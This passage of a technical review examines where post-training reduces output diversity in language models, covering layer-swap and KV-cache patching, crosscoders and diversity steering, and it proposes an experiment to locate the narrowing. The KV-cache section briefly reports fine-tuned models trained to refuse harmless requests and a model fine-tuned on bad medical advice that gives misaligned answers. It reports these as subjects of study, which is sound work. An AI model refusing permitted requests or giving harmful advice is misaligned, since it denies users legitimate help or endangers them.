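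Zhou's counts of the most probable token give more detail on what each part can do alone. With the base model's upstream states, swapping in the descendant's late layers moved the descendant's token to the top in 22.3% of cases. With the descendant's upstream states, the same swap changed the top token in 52.9% of cases. In the other 47%, the base late layers must already have put the descendant's token on top, because the full descendant always does. The upstream changes alone therefore produced the descendant's top token more often than the late changes alone, though the upstream part also contained more of the layers.

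Moving the cut doesn't identify a single depth. The interaction stayed between 1.67 and 1.80 with the cut at 40% to 60% of the depth, then fell steadily as the cut moved later, reaching 0.34 when Zhou swapped only the final layer. Some decline is expected because a later cut leaves fewer late layers to interact with the early ones.

### A late change that works on its own

Further training does not always produce the interaction. OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on mathematics, is a clear exception. On mathematics prompts, its late layers added 3.430 to the margin when they received upstream states from the base model and 3.275 when they received OpenMath2's own. Their large effect therefore did not require mathematics training in the upstream layers.

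Zhou compared OpenMath2 with other models trained from the same base model, using the same 1,400 prompts for each. The interaction was −0.54 for OpenMath2, 1.57 for Meta's instruction-tuned version, and 0.46, 1.73 and 2.20 for Tulu after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Two models trained further on plain text about code or biomedicine had interactions close to zero, although both had become better at predicting text in their field.

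In Tulu, the interaction rose most at DPO, which also narrowed the model's output in Fortier and colleagues' samples. But it rose noticeably at RLVR too, when diversity hardly changed. Zhou warns against attributing the increases to individual stages, and each checkpoint has its own set of disagreements with the base model.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence of what causes the interaction. Zhou fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short problems in one of four formats: plain text, JSON, XML or reversed text. One version of each model learned to respond to ordinary requests for a format, and the other to meaningless codes such as "DAX". Both versions had the same target answers and used the right format at least 99.8% of the time.

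The interaction was 5.56 higher with the codes on Qwen and 4.18 higher on Llama, and the difference was positive in all six pairs of training runs. Zhou suggests that the base model's upstream layers can already interpret a request for JSON, while a new code requires upstream layers that have learned its meaning. But in Llama the interaction was negative in five of the six individual runs, so the late layers usually had a larger effect when they received states from the base model's upstream layers than from their own. The experiment supports the claim that new codes make the late layers more dependent on their own upstream layers, but not that new codes always create this dependence.

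Zhou at first chose the comparison token separately for each version, found that the choices matched in only 2 of 468 cases, and switched to a shared token before combining the runs. A check using only the target token's score still gave a positive difference, of 2.15 on Qwen and 4.13 on Llama, but the interval for Qwen ran from 0.06 to 5.05.

The experiment thus shows that two descendants of one base model can learn identical answers with different divisions of work between their layers.

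### Token choice and diversity

Zhou's test measures which token is most likely, and that can change without the distribution becoming narrower. If the base model gives "river", "thief" and "teacher" probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and training exchanges the first two values, the margin moves toward the descendant's token but the entropy stays the same.

The method also misses the most straightforward kind of narrowing, in which training makes the top-ranked token more dominant. If training raises the probability of "river" from 0.40 to 0.90, both models still rank it highest, so the test skips that token. It selects only cases where training changed the top-ranked token, which are relevant to the shifts from "thief" to "river" in the metaphor experiments.

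The main test also used prompts without a chat template, because both models had to receive the same tokens. Yun and colleagues found that assistants write more varied text without their template, so their least varied text may not appear in this test. When Zhou instead let each model produce its own preceding text, the interaction was about 1.5, close to the original figure.

Zhou showed that a single token choice can affect the rest of an answer. On school mathematics problems, forcing an instruction-tuned model to use the base model's token at a point where the two disagreed lowered its accuracy by 2.5 to 3.2 percentage points, even though the model wrote everything else itself. A forced opening word could affect a story in a similar way, but accuracy on mathematics doesn't measure the size of that effect.

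### Patching one layer at a time

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, reached a more specific conclusion about depth. The experiment compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and 16 layers. It used 80 pairs of responses in which human raters had preferred one response to the other, and measured

log p(preferred response) − log p(rejected response)

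Chaudhury replaced the base model's hidden states at one layer with the tuned model's and measured how much this difference changed. The middle layers had the largest effect, while early and late layers had little. When Chaudhury regressed the effect on the distance between the two models' hidden states, the regression retained only layer 8. Chaudhury concludes that alignment is localized in the middle of the network.

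Replacing the states at one layer doesn't isolate that layer's contribution. The later layers receive only those states, so swapping them at every token position gives the same result as running the tuned model up to that layer and the base model after it. This is one of Zhou's four combinations, with the cut at a different layer each time.

The weak effect in the late layers is puzzling, because a swap at the last layer should reproduce the tuned model's predictions almost completely. If it barely changed the preference, either the complete tuned model favoured the preferred responses barely more than the base model did, or the swap covered only some of the tokens. In the first case, the large effect in the middle layers would occur only in the hybrid, not in either complete model.

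Other results weaken the claim. The regression coefficient for layer 8 is negative (−0.18), so larger changes in that layer's hidden states went with smaller gains. Hidden states taken while the tuned model read the preferred response raised the preference, and those taken from the rejected response lowered it. Those states contain information about the response's words, which could produce the same pattern without any representation of what raters like. The average effect at layer 9, about 160 in log probability, is large enough to make this explanation a serious possibility.

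Chaudhury says in one place that the tuned model was trained with supervised fine-tuning and labels it DPO in another, so the experiment can't separate the effects of those stages either. It also measured only the probabilities of two existing responses, without sampling new ones. The model's preference between those two responses could stay the same while its sampled answers became more alike or more varied.

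### Patching stored attention states

Experiments can also divide the computation by token position. At each attention layer, every token has a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, then adds a mixture of their values, weighted by how well the keys match. Programs store the keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens can influence later ones only through these keys and values.

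In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) tested whether a fine-tuned behaviour depends on how the model processes the prompt or on how it writes the answer. They trained 12 narrow behaviours into three models with up to 8 billion parameters. They then had each original model write answers using its fine-tuned version's cache, and vice versa.

Conventions such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests mostly transferred with the cache. The original model adopted them when given the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model mostly lost them when given the original's. Harmful dispositions also transferred, though less completely. One model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never gave them with its own cache, but did 4.8% of the time when the fine-tuned model supplied the cache for both the prompt and the answer.

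The results were different for skills. The original model generally could not extract database records or parse sentences when it used the fine-tuned model's cache, while the fine-tuned model mostly still could when it used the original model's cache for the prompt. This resembles Zhou's contrast between instruction-following models and OpenMath2. In both studies, a learned skill worked with states from the model that lacked the training, while a change in how the model answered usually depended on earlier computation.

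The two methods divide that earlier computation differently. Zhou's cut divides it by layer and replaces the states at all token positions, whereas a KV-cache swap divides it by token and replaces the stored vectors at every layer. The receiving model still runs all its own layers on the current token. A change that transfers through the cache could therefore come from any depth. Loos and Eberle cite an experiment by Ustaomeroglu and Qu that varied depth. Restoring the original model's hidden states at the prompt reduced misalignment most when done at earlier layers.

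A few tokens in the prompt had most of the influence, mainly those in the system prompt and chat template, including the last token before the answer. These tokens are the same in every training example, which may make it easy for fine-tuning to store a general instruction about how to answer there. This may explain why assistants' output becomes more varied when Yun and colleagues remove the template, but the different kinds of narrowing need not all be stored in the same place.

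The strength of training also changes the result. At the usual learning rate in Loos and Eberle's experiments, a model trained to answer in German stopped doing so when given the original model's cache. At twenty times that rate, 86% of its answers were still in German. When Loos and Eberle updated all the weights at a high learning rate, the fine-tuned model almost always answered in German, but its cache made the original model do so only 21% of the time. Stronger training had moved the behaviour out of the cache and into the way the model generated each token.

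The original models in these experiments were already instruction-tuned, and each behaviour required only a few thousand examples, so the results may not carry over to the much longer training that turns a base model into an assistant. The researchers sampled 20 answers per prompt and counted how often a behaviour appeared. They did not measure how much the answers differed, so 20 German stories could all have had the same plot.

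### Crosscoders

A crosscoder compares two models without swapping layers. It is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the hidden states of both models from one shared dictionary of features. Researchers can look for features that matter for reconstructing the assistant model's states but hardly matter for the base model's.

According to Loos and Eberle, Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that many features specific to a chat model are active at the chat-template tokens. Minder and colleagues recovered much of the chat model's output distribution by using its hidden states at those tokens and the base model's states everywhere else. This agrees with the cache results about the importance of the template. Comparing distributions is also closer to measuring diversity than counting top-ranked tokens is, because a distribution includes the probabilities of the alternatives. But a partial match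 could reproduce the most likely words and still miss a change in entropy, and the result doesn't link any feature to stock answers or repetition.

### Pushing parallel answers apart

The patching studies measured token choice, preference or the frequency of a behaviour. Studies of steering for diversity do measure how varied the output is, although some of their scores mix variety with quality. These studies add vectors to one model's hidden states while it writes several answers at once, rather than exchanging states between models.

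Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, collect the attention outputs of all the parallel answers at one layer and add a different vector to each. They choose the vectors to increase the volume that the outputs span. For two answers, the volume is the area of a parallelogram with the two outputs as sides, which is zero when they point in the same direction. In general, the method seeks to maximize

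log det((H + V)ᵀ(H + V)), subject to VᵀV = αI

where each column of H is the output for one answer and each column of V is the vector to add. The condition makes the added vectors perpendicular to one another and gives each a squared length of α. The set of matrices that satisfy it is a scaled Stiefel manifold, hence the method's name.

The calculation starts from random vectors perpendicular to all the current outputs. Adding such vectors at the study's stronger setting lowers the cosine similarity between two outputs of length 1 from 0.8 to 0.42. One more adjustment then increases the volume. The program repeats the calculation for every token, so an exact search would be too slow.

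In *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering*, Khanh, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had already used a similar approach for mathematics problems. Their method recomputes the vectors only at intervals and keeps adding the same ones in between. It fixes each vector's length but doesn't require the vectors to be perpendicular, and it maximizes the combined squared volumes of every subset of answers, including the full set. They report more diverse output and more accurate solutions than ordinary sampling, but acknowledge that more varied hidden states don't necessarily produce more varied reasoning.

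Zhu and colleagues first tried their method on writing software tests. Each model wrote 20 tests for a program, and the score was the share of the program's lines that at least one test ran. The table gives results at a temperature of 1, including those for two simpler ways of steering Qwen. The coverage for one test is presumably that of the best of the 20.

| Model and method | Valid syntax | Tests that run | Lines covered by one test | Lines covered by all 20 |
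|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B, ordinary sampling | 90% | 1% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B, Stiefel steering | 80% | 4% | 33.8% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, ordinary sampling | 18% | 12% | 57.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, random vectors | 22% | 16% | 68.3% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, push away from the average | 83% | 58% | 69.5% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Stiefel steering | 72% | 42% | 82.2% | 91.1% |

In Gemma, one test accounts for nearly all of the higher coverage that Zhu and colleagues present as a gain in diversity, and the other 19 tests add only one percentage point. Steering mainly raised the chance that the batch contained at least one useful test. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the paper gives Gemma's coverage under ordinary sampling as 5.4% in one table and 0% in others.

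The evidence that steering increases diversity is stronger in Qwen. With Stiefel steering, the other 19 tests added 8.9 points to the coverage of one test, compared with 2.8 points under ordinary sampling. More of the steered tests ran, which explains some of the difference. However, pushing the answers away from their average produced even more tests that ran, and the other 19 added only 4.8 points. Stiefel steering therefore seems to have made the working tests differ more from each other.

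A second experiment measured variety more directly. Two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, each wrote four scientific ideas about a keyword, and GPT-4.1 mini scored how different the ideas were on a scale of 0 to 10. At a temperature of 0.2, steering raised Qwen2.5's score from 2.68 to 5.09 and Llama 3.2's from 3.27 to 4.04. At a temperature of 1, the gains were much smaller, from 5.42 to 5.81 for Qwen2.5 and from 5.41 to 5.60 for Llama 3.2. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 without steering increased both models' scores more than steering did at 0.2.

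Steering's effect on quality varied between comparisons. In the main results for Qwen2.5 at a temperature of 1, originality rose from 6.22 to 6.30 and feasibility fell from 5.50 to 5.45. In another comparison with the same model and temperature, originality fell from 6.13 to 5.65 while feasibility rose. Steering added an average of no more than two seconds per question. None of the tests compared the steered output with human answers, so they don't show how far steering could close the gap to human writing.

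### Why the best layer for steering is not the source

Zhu and colleagues chose the layer for test writing by trying every layer on a tenth of the data and ranking the results on coverage and correctness combined. They chose layer 3 for Gemma and layer 6 for Qwen3, both early in the network. But on coverage alone, the best layer in Gemma was layer 16, almost at the end, and layer 20 covered the most lines in Qwen3.

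Steering at several different layers also increased the diversity of scientific ideas. At a temperature of 0.2, the stronger setting gave Qwen2.5 a diversity score of 4.00 at layer 10, 5.09 at layer 20 and 4.41 at layer 30, all well above the 2.68 for ordinary sampling. The scores for layers 10 and 30 come from a tenth of the keywords. If steering worked only at layers where training had removed diversity, these results would mean that training had removed it in most parts of the network.

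Steering a layer can make answers more varied even if the narrowing arose elsewhere, as long as later computation turns different states into different words. Raising the temperature or mixing in a base model's probabilities also makes answers more varied, but both act after the last layer, and neither shows that the narrowing arose there. Similarly, a vector added at layer 6 could compensate for a change that training made at layer 27.

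At a temperature of 0.2, the random vectors raised Qwen3's coverage from about 5% to 58%, although they contained no information about which alternatives the model had lost. The same vectors had almost no effect on Gemma. Models evidently differ in how sensitive they are to arbitrary disturbances, and a layer can be sensitive without being the place where training reduced diversity. Steering can also fail at a layer where training did reduce diversity, because the vector points in an unhelpful direction or later layers cancel its effect.

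### Unfamiliar hidden states

Patching and steering can both produce hidden states that did not occur in the receiving layers' training. A late layer from an assistant is adapted to the output of the assistant's earlier layers. When it receives hidden states from the base model instead, its weaker effect might mean that it lacks a signal it normally uses, or that the unfamiliar input disrupts it more generally.

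Zhou tested several versions of this objection. Putting a model's own states back into it reproduced the original scores exactly, which rules out an error in the procedure. To test whether the two models represented the same information in rotated coordinates, Zhou fitted the best rotation between them on half the prompts and applied it to the other half. The interaction barely changed, from 1.609 to 1.615. These checks make a simple mismatch unlikely, but training never produced the hybrid model, so Zhou limits the claim to how the late layers use upstream states at selected tokens.

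Steering can move states much further. The length of Zhu and colleagues' vectors depends on how similar the parallel answers are. When 20 answers are still identical, the stronger setting adds a vector about 3.2 times as long as the attention output it modifies. Applying the method to the feed-forward output instead, at the same setting, left about a quarter of Gemma's tests with valid syntax and reduced its coverage to almost nothing.

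Such damage can push measurements of diversity in either direction. Late layers that can't process their input may spread probability over many unsuitable words, which raises entropy and looks like recovered variety. They may also repeat themselves, which lowers measured diversity. In Loos and Eberle's sentence-parsing task, the fine-tuned models fell into repetition loops in 17% to 41% of answers when the original model supplied the cache throughout. Most of their other swaps left the text coherent, but a change in diversity after a swap means little unless the answers are still usable.

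## A test that would locate the narrowing

Zhou's layer swaps show what early and late layers each contribute to the choice of a token, but they don't measure how varied a model's answers are. Sampling studies measure that variety but treat the network as a single unit. Combining the two methods could show where in the network the narrowing arises. The proposed design below uses published methods, but nobody appears to have run all of it, and the entropies in its examples are invented.

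### Three accounts and their predictions

One account, late sharpening, is that post-training leaves the earlier layers representing many possible answers but changes the late layers so that they give most of the probability to one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a pattern that fits this account in *The Alignment Paradox*. They applied the logit lens to confident wrong answers that a tuned Mistral model gave to factual questions. The wrong answer's lead stayed near zero through most of the network and passed 4 points only in the last 15% of the layers. As with any logit lens result, though, the cause may lie in earlier layers.

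Another possible explanation, upstream selection, is that post-training changes the earlier layers so that they mark the text as an assistant's reply, and that the base model's late layers already narrow the options when they receive such a mark.

The remaining account is base-model narrowing, in which the base model's output varies as little as the assistant's once the prompt looks like an assistant's reply. Fortier and colleagues' experiments with a greeting suggest that this happens.

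The table shows the next-token entropy, in bits, that each account would predict if it were the whole explanation.

| Account | Base upstream, base late | Base upstream, tuned late | Tuned upstream, base late | Tuned upstream, tuned late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late sharpening | 3.0 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Upstream selection | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Base-model narrowing, after a greeting | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

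Base-model narrowing is compatible with either of the other two explanations. It does not predict which layers of a tuned model narrow its output when the prompt contains no greeting, so testing it requires changing the prompt as well as swapping layers.

### Prompts and models

The experiment needs short prompts and long ones, each answered by many people. After a short prompt such as "Time is a", each likely next word is nearly a separate idea, so entropy roughly measures the number of ideas. Researchers would probably have to collect human answers to the short prompts in person, because crowd workers may use a chatbot. Peeperkorn and colleagues' 53 story prompts already have at least 50 human stories each. Thennal D K and Hatzel controlled length and copying more tightly, but they have only two human stories per prompt, which is too few to estimate the spread for any single prompt.

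*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) starts the base models' stories with "Once upon a time" to keep them on task, but asks the instruction-tuned models to write a story with that beginning. The instruction-tuned models' stories were much less diverse. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) similarly gives the Olmo 2 base model plain prompts and its descendants prompts in a chat template. In both designs, part of the measured difference may come from the prompt.

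Huang and colleagues separated the two influences by also testing the tuned models on the base models' plain prompts. Removing the template reduced confident errors from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral, from 637 to 108 in Llama 3 and from 924 to 378 in Qwen3. The base models made 63, 18 and 92 such errors, respectively. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the weights, but in Llama and Qwen, removing the template eliminated most of the extra errors. In the proposed experiment, all four combinations of layers would therefore receive identical tokens, once as plain text and once in the template.

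Tulu 3 would be a good model for this test because its SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints were trained in sequence, starting from the Llama 3.1 base model. Olmo 3 is less convenient because its Instruct training started from a Think checkpoint.

All the models should write continuations of the same length and sample at a temperature of 1 without top-p.

### Two outcomes

Next-token entropy takes little compute to measure, since one pass through each hybrid gives the whole distribution. Semantic diversity takes more because each hybrid has to write perhaps 50 continuations. Both measures are necessary because a model could vary its opening words and still give every story the same plot, or begin every story the same way and then vary the plots.

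In the test closest to free writing, Zhou took short continuations from the unmixed models and scored them with all four combinations of upstream and late layers. The hybrids did not write freely themselves. The interaction between upstream and late layers was 1.17 for the first token and 2.71 when the score also covered the next eight. A test of one token may therefore miss much of the effect on a whole answer.

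### A worked example

Suppose the four combinations give these entropies for the word after "Time is a":

| Upstream layers | Late layers | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Base | Tuned | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| Tuned | Base | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Tuned | Tuned | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Post-training removes 2.1 bits in total. Swapping in the tuned late layers removes 0.4 bits if they receive the base model's states and 0.9 bits if they receive the tuned model's. Swapping in the tuned upstream layers removes 1.2 bits if the late layers are the base model's and 1.7 bits if they are the tuned model's. Averaged over the two possible orders of swapping, the upstream layers account for 1.45 bits, or 69% of the loss, and the late layers for 0.65 bits.

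This pattern would favour upstream selection as the main explanation. The effective number of words falls from eight to 3.5 when the base model's late layers, which post-training did not change, receive tuned states. Late sharpening alone would have left the number at eight. Upstream selection isn't the whole explanation, though, because on its own it would have lowered the number to 1.9.

The separate effects of the two swaps add up to only 1.6 bits, so the other 0.5 appears only when both sets of layers are tuned. This interaction depends on the scale, so it does not by itself show that the tuned late layers have learned to respond to the tuned states. Counted in effective words, the late swap removes 1.9 words after base states and 1.6 after tuned ones, so the interaction changes sign. The upstream layers have the larger effect on both scales. Their swap removes 4.5 words with base late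 layers and 4.2 with tuned ones.

Researchers can't test base-model narrowing with these four values. They would need to repeat the measurements with an assistant's greeting before the prompt. If the base model's entropy fell from 3.0 bits to about 0.9, the greeting alone would be enough to produce an equally narrow distribution. If it fell only to 2.5, the greeting would account for less than a quarter of the gap. A neutral opening of the same length would show how much of the fall would occur with any extra text.

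Equal entropy would still be weak evidence that the two models narrow in the same way, since they may give high probability to different words, as they did in the metaphor experiments. Researchers should also measure how much the two distributions overlap, by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each word and adding these up.

### The closest published pilot

Zhang, Wang and Soh already ran part of this experiment in *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026). They took tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, restored the base model's weights in one continuous range of layers, and generated text with the resulting hybrids.

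To choose the range, they used requests for a random character, such as a whole number from 0 to 5. They measured validity as the total probability of the allowed answers, and diversity as the entropy among those answers. They tried every range and, among those that kept at least 90% of the tuned model's validity, chose the one with the highest entropy.

The chosen layer ranges also increased diversity on other tasks. In creative writing, semantic diversity rose by 42.5% on average, while a judge model's quality scores fell by 2.1%. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US national park, the entropy over correct answers more than doubled and the share of correct answers fell by 1.8%. Averaging the base and tuned weights across the whole network raised diversity in creative writing by only 27.3% and lowered quality by 6.0%, so it seems to matter which layers change.

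For Llama, the chosen range was layers 12 to 17 of 32, counting from 0, all before Zhou's cut at layer 19. On the questions with many correct answers, Zhang, Wang and Soh also tried restoring the same number of layers at the beginning or end of the network. Restoring the early layers made little difference, and restoring the late ones recovered less diversity than restoring the chosen range. This counts against late sharpening as the main explanation in Llama. Restoring layers gives better evidence about location than steering does, because it reverses the change that training made instead of adding a new one.

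The Qwen result is harder to use. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so the range given for it, 12 to 27, is its last 16 layers. The late control should therefore be the same model, but it reportedly gave many more wrong answers, so at least one of the descriptions must be mistaken.

Zhang, Wang and Soh's search could supply much of the missing evidence. They tried restoring every possible range of layers to the base model's weights, which took an hour or less per model on one GPU. Restoring a range that starts at the first layer gives a hybrid with base early layers and tuned later ones, and restoring a range that ends at the last layer gives the reverse, so the search built both hybrids at every possible cut. They plot only the ranges with the best trade-offs between validity and diversity. Results for every range, on prompts that people have also answered, would complete the next-token half of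 the proposed experiment.

### Cut points and damaged hybrids

A single cut could fall in the middle of the layers that matter, so the experiment should repeat the swaps at several depths. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this at every layer boundary and in both directions, using three speech recognition models. Hybrids of the original model and a checkpoint from early in fine-tuning often transcribed badly. The depth of the worst mismatch differed between models and between training steps, and the mismatch generally shrank as the fine-tuned model recovered.

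In a test of metaphors, such failures could look like diversity. Researchers should therefore also ask each hybrid some factual questions, and distrust its entropy measurement if its accuracy is far below that of both parent models.

*Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) combined layers from two fine-tuned versions of one base model and put averaged layers between them to soften the boundary. The averaged layers brought no statistically significant benefit, but both versions had received little fine-tuning, and averaged layers might help more after full post-training.

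Researchers can also check whether the swapped states are unusual for the layers that receive them. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, measures a state's distance from the average of ordinary states, scaled by how much those states vary in each direction, and by default flags distances above 2. If the distance isn't adjusted for the number of dimensions, that threshold could flag ordinary states, because a typical draw from a normal distribution with 4,096 dimensions is about 64 from the average. Comparing the distance with those of ordinary states held out of the calculation would be safer. An unusual state also isn't necessarily a fault, because the experiment partly studies the difference between tuned and base states.

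### More good answers or more errors

A rise in entropy can come from good answers or bad ones. If Q is the total probability of good answers and h(Q) is the entropy of the split between good and bad, then

H = h(Q) + Q × H(good) + (1 − Q) × H(bad)

Eight equally likely good answers give 3.0 bits of entropy. A model that splits half its probability equally between two good answers and the other half equally among eight nonsense answers also gives 3.0 bits. Only H(good) and Q together distinguish these cases.

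Zhang, Wang and Soh calculate Q and H(good) for random characters using a list of allowed answers. For metaphors, researchers could collect answers from 200 people, build the list from the answers of 100, and count how many of the other 100 people's answers appear on it. If 85% do, a model that gives the list a total probability of 85% covers the human range about as well as another group of people would. A good metaphor that nobody wrote would count as bad, so raters should also judge the model's most probable answers outside the list.

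For stories, raters would first remove the unusable ones. The comparison would then need equal numbers from each combination, because the Vendi score tends to rise with sample size. Karouzos and colleagues found that correct answers to school mathematics problems contained about 1.7 effective kinds in the base model and 1.3 to 1.6 in the finished models. But the base model had only about 8.5 correct answers out of 16, while the finished models had about 15, so comparing equal numbers would probably have shown a larger gap.

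### Repeated training runs

To measure how much of the pattern is due to chance, researchers would have to train several smaller descendants of one base model and run the swaps on each. They could, for example, train some on varied instruction data and others on data from a single source, and see whether the upstream layers' share of the loss differs.

Chen and colleagues give a bound for such comparisons. If two recipes have the same effect, the chance that all the results from one lie above all the results from the other, or all below, is at most

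2 × n₁! × n₂! / (n₁ + n₂)!

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. This is 1 in 10 with three runs of each recipe and 1 in 35 with four. All the measurements should use the same type of GPU, because Chen and colleagues found that changing it could alter their results about as much as a new training seed did.

They also give a reason to fix the main cut, the scale and the prompts before seeing any results. In a preregistered causal test, the interaction they predicted reversed at two of three settings, and the third failed their validity check. Researchers who chose a setting afterwards could easily have reported whichever sign they preferred.
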